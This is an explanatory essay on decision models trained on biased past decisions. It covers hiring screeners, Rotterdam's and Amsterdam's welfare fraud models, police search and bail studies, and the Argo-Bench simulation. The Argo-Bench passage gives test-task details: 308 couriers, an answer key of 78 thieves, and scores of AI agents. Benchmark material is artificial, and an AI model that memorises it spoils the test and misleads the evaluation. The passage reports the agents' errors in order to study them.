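*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play online games rather than on their résumés. The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022, so they predate the latest generation of screening tools.

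The models learned from past hires, but not from recruiters' decisions to reject people. For each role, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 current employees and trained a model to distinguish them from random profiles in its database. This resembles the second design in the Amazon example. A trait can raise an applicant's score because it helps people do the job, or because the employer has long preferred people who have it. Employers could choose their best workers as examples, but the comparison group did not consist of employees who had done badly, so the model could not learn what separated good workers from bad ones.

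Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Across all jobs, its models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90 percent of the rate for white applicants. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators treat a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign.

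The gaps were larger in particular jobs than in the overall figures. Bommasani and colleagues looked for positions where the models recommended a group at less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They found such a gap for Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions and for Asian applicants in 5.3 percent. Those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black people and 15 percent of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group in those jobs, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

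Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race, and the researchers excluded positions where too few did, so they think the true totals are higher. Their figures cannot show whether the gaps came from an inherited hiring preference or from real differences in how well applicants would have done the job.

The researchers also found that 4 percent of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, and if ten decisions at that rate were independent, about one person in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so a poor result could affect someone's applications to several employers. In a few cases, different employers used the same model.

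For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what would result if the companies decided independently. The two datasets cover different jobs and countries, so the comparison does not prove that sharing a vendor caused the difference.

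Rejected applicants might succeed by applying more widely. The researchers ran 939 people through 495 of the vendor's models, and every person received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of jobs, people needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

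### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether a vendor can be liable for results like these. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that its system for recommending applicants discriminates by race, age and disability (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, N.D. Cal. 2025). Four other plaintiffs over 40 say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time.

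In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other people can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage. The court found he had adequately alleged that all the applicants were subject to a single policy, Workday's use of its AI system to score, sort, rank or screen them. People aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join.

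Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the California district court hearing the case reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. On 6 March 2026 the court ruled on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little.

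The case moved forward again in June 2026, when Judge Rita Lin allowed some claims under California law to proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit Against Workday's AI* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover its screening of people outside California for jobs elsewhere. These rulings decide only which claims can continue and do not determine whether Workday's system discriminated.

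## Fraud models trained on past investigations: Rotterdam, Amsterdam and a simulated company

A welfare office finds out whether a recipient has broken the rules only if somebody investigates, so its records, like a lender's, cover only the people its staff picked. Unlike a lender, it could still find out about the others, because whether they reported their income correctly doesn't depend on anyone checking. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained models on cases their staff had picked. In a simulated delivery company, an AI agent learned from a fraud system's past actions in much the same way, but the researchers knew who was guilty.

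### How Rotterdam built its model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it scored each of them for the risk of breaking the rules, using a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped to build. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent almost two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed it, without the labels, in the source code of some charts.

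The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree uses the answers to up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether they are female, to assign them a number. Each new tree is built to correct the earlier trees' errors. The model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Every year the city ranked all recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators reportedly counted the toothbrushes in others' homes.

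The trees could use 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood and about 20 measures of language. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments. The software turned any written comment into a 1 and an empty box into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as praise. The model could therefore learn from such a box only whether a caseworker had written anything, which depends on the caseworker's habits as well as on the recipient.

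Rotterdam trained its model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. The label recorded whether investigators had found a violation, but did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form. The city had chosen some of these people by lot and others by theme, such as all the men in one postcode, and had investigated others after anonymous tips. From 2017 the model selected the people for up to a third of each year's investigations, and the city retrained it annually on data that included those cases.

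### How the route into the records can distort the model

Investigators had found violations in about half of the training cases, but in only about 21 percent of a sample that the city drew at random. If, say, a fifth of the training cases came from random draws, the violation rate among the rest would have been about 57 percent. The way someone came to the city's attention therefore strongly predicted their label, and any trait that was more common among people who came through routes with higher violation rates could look like a sign of fraud.

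Lighthouse gives the example of a city that investigates women mainly because of tips. Suppose 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women break the rules. The city investigates 1,000 men chosen at random and finds 200 violations. It also investigates 1,000 women whom neighbours have reported, and because half the tips are right, it finds 500. A model trained on these 2,000 cases rates women as two and a half times as risky as men. Every label is correct, but the way the city chose the cases causes the error.

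Investigating one group more often does not by itself produce this error. If the city had drawn 2,000 women at random instead of 1,000, it would have found 400 violations, and the rate would still be 20 percent. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), from a panel convened by the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit, misses this point. It warns that in systems like Rotterdam's, a group's over-representation in the data leads to ever higher risk scores for that group. That can happen if the city counts violations without dividing by investigations, or treats everyone it never checked as innocent. Rotterdam did neither, since its training data contained only people it had investigated. A loop there would need another cause, such as investigators who search some groups more thoroughly or a selection method that picks likelier offenders from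 one group than from another.

Young people, by contrast, were underrepresented. Rotterdam's training set had 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, nearly three times as important as the next, and younger people got higher scores. If half of those 52 had a violation, a rough 95 percent range for the true rate among similar people would be 36 to 64 percent, assuming the city drew them at random. The model could also learn about age from people in their thirties and forties, but it was mostly extrapolating for anyone under 27.

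### Rescoring everyone with one trait changed

Lighthouse wanted to know how much a single trait affected the score. Comparing real groups is not enough, because groups such as mothers and childless men differ in age, income and housing as well as in sex and parenthood, and any of these could explain a gap in their scores.

The journalists therefore made two copies of the training data. To test sex, they changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left all other details alone, and ran both copies through the model. For a person with other details *c*, the effect of sex is

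score(*c*, woman) − score(*c*, man)

They averaged this difference over everyone and counted how many people in each copy passed the threshold for high risk, which they set at the top tenth of scores in the original data. Some inputs had to change together, and Lighthouse found more than 130 such dependencies. For example, the test for parenthood changed both whether a person had children and how many, to keep the two inputs consistent.

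| Trait | Comparison of real groups | Same people with the trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | People who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be high-risk as those who had | With poor Dutch on every measure, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk as with good Dutch |
| Sex | Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's | Scores were almost 0.02 higher as women, who were 1.25 times as likely to be high-risk |
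| Parenthood | Parents were high-risk at almost 1.7 times the overall rate | With one child, people were high-risk at 1.09 times the overall rate |

The two columns differ most for parenthood. Being a parent raised the score slightly, but most of the gap between actual parents and non-parents came from traits that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a long relationship. For sex, other traits that differed between men and women partly hid the penalty for being a woman, so an auditor who looked only at average scores would have estimated the penalty at half its true size.

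Averages also hide how much the effect varies from person to person. In a tree, the answer to one question determines which questions come next, so the same trait can matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes how Pepita Ceelie, whom the model had selected for investigation in 2021, entered her own details into a reconstruction of it. Changing her sex from male to female raised her score from just over 0.4 to 0.51, several times the average effect. (Investigators had asked her about €150 that her brother sent for her sixtieth birthday. They took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.)

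Penalties for different traits could also add up. When Lighthouse gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother with money problems and poor Dutch, the model rated more than 26 percent high-risk, over five times the share when everyone had the opposite traits. But changing several traits at once can produce combinations that few real people have, such as being 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for these cases are weak evidence of how it treated real recipients. Lighthouse repeated its tests on artificial data built to resemble the original and got mostly similar results.

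### What the audit left open

The audit showed how the model used a given trait, but not whether that use was right or where the model had learned the pattern. To find out, Lighthouse would have needed the labels and a record of how the city had selected each person, but Rotterdam refused to provide either.

The model may have learned its penalty for poor Dutch from how past cases were selected. Tips or themed investigations may have brought in migrants who were more likely than average to have a violation. But people with poor Dutch may also make more mistakes. Rotterdam says many violations come from a rule that recipients must promptly report small changes in their finances or living situation, and many recipients do not understand the procedure. If people with poor Dutch do make more mistakes, the model treated a real difference in mistakes as a difference in fraud. El Aazani and colleagues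 accepted that low literacy could indicate a risk of errors, but rejected using it to choose whom to put through a stressful check. They would have allowed more use of such variables to offer people help.

The training data differed so much from the random sample that the old selection probably caused some of the model's bias, but nobody outside the city can tell how much. The city could find out by checking whether the model's predictions held for people it had selected at random.

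Rotterdam accepted that its model was biased. The model's code included a script to test whether it flagged some groups too often. The city told Lighthouse that it had never used the script but had run similar tests, found over-represented groups and changed the inputs four times. It later agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some people born in the Netherlands also read poorly. The model was also not very useful. The city's own evaluation found it 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. If that refers to violations found per investigation, investigators found about 32 violations for every 100 people the model selected, compared with 21 for every 100 selected at random.

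### Amsterdam leaves out the demographic inputs

Amsterdam started designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid such problems. Smart Check screened new applications for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's model scored people already receiving it. An Amsterdam caseworker normally reads each application and sends the doubtful ones to an investigator. The city wanted Smart Check to take over that first step, flag fewer people and find more applications with real errors.

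The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. It chose an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate curves that staff can inspect. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

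The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label in different ways.

Amsterdam judged fairness by counting false positives, meaning applications the model flagged that did not need investigating. There are several ways to count them, and these can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows one set of results for the first model.

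| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the second and third measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that each group should carry the same burden of needless investigations.

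The figures also imply that staff had judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this data, and 47 percent of the Dutch ones, to be worth investigating. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all four measures. It matters a great deal whether the difference is real or comes from how staff chose and labelled the cases, but the figures don't show which.

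### Four sets of errors

Amsterdam also measured how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged people from each group, which few institutions do before introducing a model. The city then tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. After adjusting the model, the city used it on real applications in a 2023 pilot. The table below shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

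| | Caseworkers | First model | Adjusted model, before the pilot | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or non-Dutch | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Men or women | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parents or non-parents | Not checked | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

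The first model's errors fell more heavily on non-Dutch applicants and men, while the caseworkers' fell more heavily on Dutch applicants and women, so the model had not simply copied the caseworkers' screening. Critics had expected it to repeat the caseworkers' prejudices. Sennay Ghebreab, director of a University of Amsterdam research lab that the city consulted, had warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud.

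One possible explanation is that the caseworkers' bias caused the opposite bias in the model. If they were too quick to send Dutch applications to investigators, many of those investigations would find nothing, and the applications would enter the training data labeled "not investigation-worthy". A model trained on this data would learn that such applications are usually fine and would flag fewer of them. This explanation fits the lower share of Dutch cases judged worth investigating, and the same reasoning applies to women.

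Other explanations fit the nationality gap equally well. Investigators may have judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly than the caseworkers did, in which case the bias entered through the labels at the second step. Non-Dutch applicants may also have made more real errors, perhaps because the forms were in a foreign language. In either case the model could learn the difference without nationality as an input, because other inputs, such as the number of past addresses, may differ between people who grew up in the city and people who moved there.

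### How the city reweighted the data

To remove the bias against migrants, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had found worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom staff had not, and less weight to all other applicants.

Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants are labeled "investigation-worthy". The aim is to make the data look as if 50 applicants in each group had that label.

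| | Cases | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict the label, so an input that is only a proxy for nationality doesn't help either. The city needs nationality to calculate the weights, but the model never receives it. Unlike deleting proxies one by one, weighting doesn't require anyone to identify them first.

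Reweighting in effect assumes that the gap in the labels should not be there. If the gap came from biased selection or labelling, reweighting corrects it. If non-Western applicants really did make more errors, the adjusted model will miss some of those errors and flag other applications instead. The city had no random sample of applications with which to check which was true.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants from 2021 and 2022 at almost the same rate, as the city had wanted. But the city had adjusted only for nationality, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment for migrant women, for example.

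### Why the bias reversed in the pilot

The pilot lasted about three months and covered nearly 1,600 applications. (Lighthouse dates it from June to August 2023, while Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for the system, gives April to July.) Internal tests had suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications worth investigating. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men.

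Lighthouse attributes the excess of flags to the threshold. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, so the model predicted far more problems than a normal batch of applications contains, and a threshold of 0.56 was too low. Raising it would have been easy. The threshold does not explain why the errors moved from one group to another, which Lighthouse calls less straightforward.

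The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city chose its weights using older cases, and if the gap between the groups was smaller among the 2023 applicants, the same correction would put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. This would not explain the result for women, because the city never adjusted for sex. The applicants may have changed in other ways between the two periods, or the staff who checked the model's flags may have used a different standard. The pilot's errors also fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had, which may be relevant. In both cases employees decided whether a flag had been justified, so if they cleared Dutch applicants and women more readily, both groups would have extra false positives.

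Some of the reversal could also be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if there were no real difference between the sexes. Chance would be a much weaker explanation if the rates were 20 percent and 24.4 percent, also a 22 percent difference, because a gap at least that large would appear only about one time in 30.

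The pilot was poorly suited to distinguishing these explanations. Lighthouse says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no comparison group from the same months. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have seen whether the caseworkers' errors had also changed.

Amsterdam ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on consultants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop as early as March 2022. Caseworkers went back to screening the applications. The city had found that their screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center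 article.

### A simulated company where the thieves are known

In both cities, nobody knew how many violations the old selection had overlooked. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating a company. It tests AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on the records of an invented New York food delivery platform with 81 million orders. The simulation determines which couriers steal food, so the researchers know every thief, but the agents get only the data that the company's own analysts would have.

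In one task, the company's automated risk engine warns suspicious couriers and deactivates some of them. The agent must review 308 couriers whom the engine first warned in the second half of the year and never deactivated. It should deactivate those who steal orders, and the grader's answer key lists 78 couriers. The instructions describe how the theft works and what it costs, and present the engine's treatment of couriers it warned in the first half of the year as a guide to telling thieves from unlucky couriers.

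OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running at high reasoning effort, followed this advice. It labelled couriers from the first half as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft, and treated the rest as honest. It then trained several kinds of model on these labels and reached an AUROC of 0.932 on later cases, an excellent score.

The engine's record for the first half was as follows.

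| | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Left alone | 254 | 202 | 456 |
| Total | 453 | 206 | 659 |

A deactivation was very good evidence of theft, but 56 percent of the couriers left alone were thieves too, so being left alone was no evidence of honesty. The engine had caught only 44 percent of the thieves it had warned. Astra's models were therefore learning to distinguish the thieves the engine catches from a mixture of honest couriers and thieves it misses. The AUROC measured how well they did that, just as the agreement figure at St George's measured how well its program matched the selectors.

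Such a model was very poorly suited to the task, because all 308 couriers in the queue were people the engine had decided not to deactivate, and a model that had learned the engine's rule would tend to clear them. After applying cost thresholds and other rules of its own, Astra deactivated one courier, who was not one of the 78 thieves it was supposed to find. Astra described the labels in its notes as proxies and not independent proof of intent, but used them anyway.

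A shorter version of the instructions left out the description of the scheme, its economics and the advice about the engine's history. Astra, run at the same setting with this version, compared physical evidence about deliveries with the buildings they were meant to go to. It deactivated 65 couriers, including 40 of the 78 targets and nobody innocent. The other 25 were graded neutral, meaning they were bad accounts but not the kind the task asked for. Astra scored 59.2 out of 100.

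Other models showed the same tendency. Across 47 combinations of model and effort level, the average score was 8.8 with the longer instructions and 32.0 with the shorter ones. Scores were higher with the shorter instructions in 37 combinations, lower in six and the same in four.

Tomitsuka and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from this result. The longer instructions recommended the labels that Astra used, so the result shows that wording can steer a model, not that a model would choose bad labels on its own. The two versions also differed in three ways, and each combination ran only once per version. The comparison doesn't prove that trained classifiers are worse than simple rules either. But it does resemble what happens in real organisations, where a manager may tell an analyst to learn from past enforcement because everyone assumes it was sound.

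Astra's mistake also differs from Rotterdam's. Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had investigated, so the labels recorded what investigators found. Astra's labels mostly recorded what the engine did, and Astra labelled everyone the engine had ignored as innocent. A lender that counts refused borrowers as defaults makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction.

### Investigating some people at random

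A random check would have quickly exposed the problem in the simulated company. If someone had properly investigated ten randomly chosen couriers from the 456 whom the engine left alone, they would have found five or six thieves on average. The chance of finding none is about one in 3,900.

Random checks also improve what a model learns over time. Insurers usually investigate the claims that their model scores highest, then update the model with the results. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show how this can go wrong. In their simulation, a claim has two characteristics, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the probability of fraud is

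P(fraud | *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂)))

The true weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are both 1, but the insurer starts out believing that they are 2 and 1. The claim with the highest score always has both characteristics at their maximum of 1, so the insurer investigates only claims of that type. It finds that about 88 percent of them are fraudulent and can infer that the weights add up to 2. But weights of 1.5 and 0.5 also add up to 2, and an insurer that settled on them would put the probability of fraud at 82 percent when only the first characteristic is present and 62 percent when only the second is. The true figure is 73 percent in both cases. More investigations of the same type of claim cannot correct this error. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled on wrong values.

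Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims by a weighted lottery, in which a claim's chance of being investigated is proportional to its predicted risk. If three claims have predicted risks of 60, 30 and 10 percent and the insurer can investigate only one, those percentages are also their chances of being picked. Most investigations are still of suspicious claims, but some claims of every type are investigated. In the simulation, this method recovered the true weights.

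They also compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard method for the bandit problems discussed under hiring. Their version divided claims into 50 groups and learned a separate fraud rate for each. It soon learned which groups had high rates, but its estimates for low-risk groups stayed poor because it rarely investigated them. This would be a drawback for a city checking whether it had wrongly suspected a group, because the city would need a good estimate of a low rate.

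The evidence for the weighted lottery comes entirely from simulations in which the insurer's model had the right mathematical form. Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a selection method will lead the model to the true weights if the investigated claims vary enough to tell the weights apart. They did prove that an insurer can update its model as if it had drawn claims at random, provided that both its selection and the likelihood of fraud depend only on recorded characteristics. Anonymous tips break that condition because a neighbour who reports someone may know something that isn't in the file. Cases that start with a tip therefore need separate treatment, even if the city adopts a lottery for the rest.

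For Rotterdam, El Aazani and colleagues recommended combining a model with expert-written profiles and continuous random sampling. The results from the random samples could show whether the other two methods were biased. Rotterdam already drew random samples, but it mixed the results into the model's training data. Keeping them separate would have given the city a fair test of its model at no extra cost.

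A simple random sample may include too few people from small groups. About 7 percent of Rotterdam's recipients were under 27, so a sample of 1,000 would include around 70 of them. If 21 percent of those had a violation, the estimated rate for the group would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way. Randomly selecting 400 people under 27 would reduce the margin to about 4 points. The city would then have to give each of these young people less weight when calculating figures for all recipients.

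Random investigations can harm innocent people. In Rotterdam, about 79 of every 100 people drawn at random would have done nothing wrong, and an investigation can frighten even someone with nothing to hide. If the model really found 32 violations per 100 investigations, replacing 100 of its choices with random ones would uncover about 11 fewer violations and subject 11 more innocent people to investigation. A city can limit the harm by checking documents first and visiting homes only when the documents raise a question. Amsterdam re-examined old applications without consequences for anyone, and it could have included a random sample of those the model did not flag, which would have shown what the model missed.

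Even if a city chooses whom to investigate by lottery, the labels will be biased if investigators look harder at some people's bank statements, or call the same mistake a violation for one applicant and a slip for another. Amsterdam would have had this problem even with a random sample, because its staff disagreed about what "investigation-worthy" meant. Having two investigators independently label some of the same files would show how large the problem is.

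After suspending its model in 2021, Rotterdam began choosing people for investigation at random, according to the 2023 Pulitzer Center article. Those cases would make a better training set than the original 12,707, as long as the city records which ones it chose at random.

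## Bail and police searches: when learning from biased decisions reverses the bias

Police officers find out whether someone is carrying contraband only by searching them, much as a welfare office finds a violation only by investigating. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) studied models trained on the searches of prejudiced officers. They showed that, under certain conditions, the more biased the officers were against a group, the lower the model rates that group's risk. They call this bias reversal. It is the opposite of what many people assume, often summed up as "bias in, bias out", which is that a model trained on such searches will be prejudiced too.

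### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose officers stop 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and everyone has the same recorded facts, such as age, place and time. The officers also notice how people behave but don't write it down. In each group, 100 people behave very suspiciously, and 30 percent of them carry contraband. Another 200 behave slightly suspiciously, and 12 percent of them carry it. Of the other 700, 3 percent carry it. Each group therefore contains 75 people with contraband.

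The officers judge these risks correctly, but they search people in group B only if the chance of contraband is at least 20 percent, and people in group A if it is at least 10 percent. They therefore search 100 people from group B and find contraband on 30 of them, a hit rate of 30 percent. They search 300 people from group A and find it on 54, a hit rate of 18 percent.

| What the model predicts | Training cases | Score for group A | Score for group B |
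|---|---|---|---|
| Whether officers searched the person | Everyone stopped | 30% | 10% |
| Whether the search found contraband | Only people searched | 18% | 30% |
| Whether officers searched the person and found contraband | Everyone stopped | 5.4% | 3% |
| (True share with contraband) | | 7.5% | 7.5% |

A model trained to predict searches copies the officers' bias. A model trained on hits among the people searched rates group A as the lower risk. The officers' bias caused that lower rating, because both groups would have scored 30 percent if officers had used the 20 percent threshold for both. If they had searched everyone in group A, its score would have been the correct 7.5 percent.

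A reversed bias still leads to unequal treatment. If the police searched everyone with a score of at least 20 percent, they would search all of group B and nobody from group A, although the two groups are equally likely to carry contraband. They would then find contraband on only 7.5 percent of group B, and a model retrained on those searches would give group B a much lower score than group A had before. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, which deals with decisions such as hiring and lending, proves that simple solutions do not guarantee fairness over time when outcomes are missing for the people who were not selected.

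### Three conditions

Bias reversal requires selective labels, a biased threshold, and information that the officers used but the data lack. In Rambachan and Roth's theory, officers search someone from the group they are biased against when

P(contraband | *x*, *u*, group) ≥ *c* − τ

where *x* is what the file records, *u* is what only the officer sees, *c* is the threshold for everyone else and τ measures the bias. In the example, *c* is 20 percent and τ is 10 percentage points. Raising τ adds searches of people who are less risky than anyone already searched, so the hit rate among people with the same file can only fall or stay the same.

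The reversal disappears from the example if any one of the conditions is missing. If officers searched everybody, both groups would score 7.5 percent. If officers applied the same threshold to both groups, both would score 30 percent. If the file recorded behaviour, the model would learn that very suspicious people carry contraband 30 percent of the time in either group.

The result still holds if officers make random errors when estimating risk, as long as the errors are unrelated to the hidden information and follow a suitable distribution. It does not require these errors, whereas Cowgill's theory of hiring relies on recruiters being inconsistent.

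The same argument applies when prejudice leads decision-makers to select fewer people from a group instead of more. A manager who demands more from Black applicants will hire fewer of them, but those hired will tend to be better in ways their files don't show. A model trained on their performance will then score Black applicants higher than it would have if the manager had been fair. The theory also implies that a group held to a lower standard will get worse scores.

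In Li and colleagues' hiring study, though, Black and Hispanic interviewees were hired less often than others. If recruiters had held them to a higher standard when choosing whom to interview, the theory would predict that they would be hired more often, other things being equal. Either recruiters did not apply a higher standard, or something else outweighed its effect.

Removing race from the model makes the direction of the bias harder to predict. If other variables reveal race perfectly, removing it has no effect. But suppose nearly all white residents live in the east of a city, nearly all Black residents live in the west, and the model uses only the district. If biased officers make extra, mostly fruitless searches of the few Black people in the east, the hit rate there falls. The model then predicts fewer hits for everyone in the east, and most of the people who benefit are white.

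### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on New York City's "stop, question and frisk" records from 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They left out stops without a search, because only a search reveals whether someone had contraband, and limited the data to Black and non-Hispanic white people.

They first trained a model on half of these searches, using age, sex, build, time, place, race and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then used it to estimate the risk in the other half and treated searches below a chosen threshold as if they hadn't happened. They controlled how biased the simulated officers were by setting a lower threshold for Black people than for white people. They always kept half of the searches, but varied the share involving Black people from 80 to 95 percent. They then trained new models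 on these altered records, leaving out the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for information that only an officer has.

As the bias grew, a model trained to predict which of the remaining searches found contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models trained to predict who was searched, or who was both searched and found with contraband, placed more Black people in that half. Both results match the theory's predictions.

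The records were real, but the researchers created the differences in bias. They started with people whom real officers had chosen to search, so the experiment cannot show how a model would treat everyone the police stop. It also cannot show how much the real officers' bias had already altered the records.

### When the old bias returns

The theory assumes that officers record the results of searches honestly. In the example, group A's hit rate would match group B's if officers falsely recorded contraband on 36 of the 246 innocent people they searched in group A. More false records than that would give group A the higher score. Officers could produce the same error by ignoring contraband on people from group B.

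*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of biased records by changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. Models trained on the altered labels recognised fewer of that group's true positives, while in several datasets the rate for the advantaged group stayed about the same. Even weak label errors like these could make it better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data.

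The reversal also does not occur if an analyst counts everyone who was not searched as innocent. As the third row of the table shows, officers found contraband on 54 people in group A but only 30 in group B, because they searched three times as many people in group A.

In bail cases, the effect depends on which outcome the analyst fills in for detained defendants. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that these defendants almost always appear in court because the jail brings them there. If the analyst treats those appearances like those of released defendants, a group that judges detain more often will look safer than it is. If the analyst assumes that all detained defendants would have fled, the group will look more dangerous.

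### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model could decide better than judges which defendants to release before trial. They used 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. New York judges are supposed to base this decision on the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, so the model predicted that risk. Its inputs included the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

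Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. They found such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

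Both figures depend on what detained defendants would have done if released, which the researchers estimated from released defendants with similar files. But judges may also act on things missing from the file, such as evasiveness in court. If they read such signs correctly, releasing the people they detained would lead to more failures than the simulation predicts.

Kleinberg and colleagues replied by comparing strict and lenient judges. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so judges who work in the same court at similar times should see similar defendants. A strict judge jails some people whom a lenient judge would release, and the lenient judge's records show how such people behave. The researchers could start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and let the model choose which of them to jail, using only known outcomes. If stricter judges had followed the model,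 they could have achieved the same results with only 48.2 percent of the additional jailings. If they had jailed as many people as they did but let the model choose the additional ones, they could have prevented 75.8 percent more failures.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the case files. It captured the judges' shared habits but nothing a judge had noticed about a particular defendant in court. Its decisions were better than the judges', so on average, departing from those habits made the judges' decisions worse.

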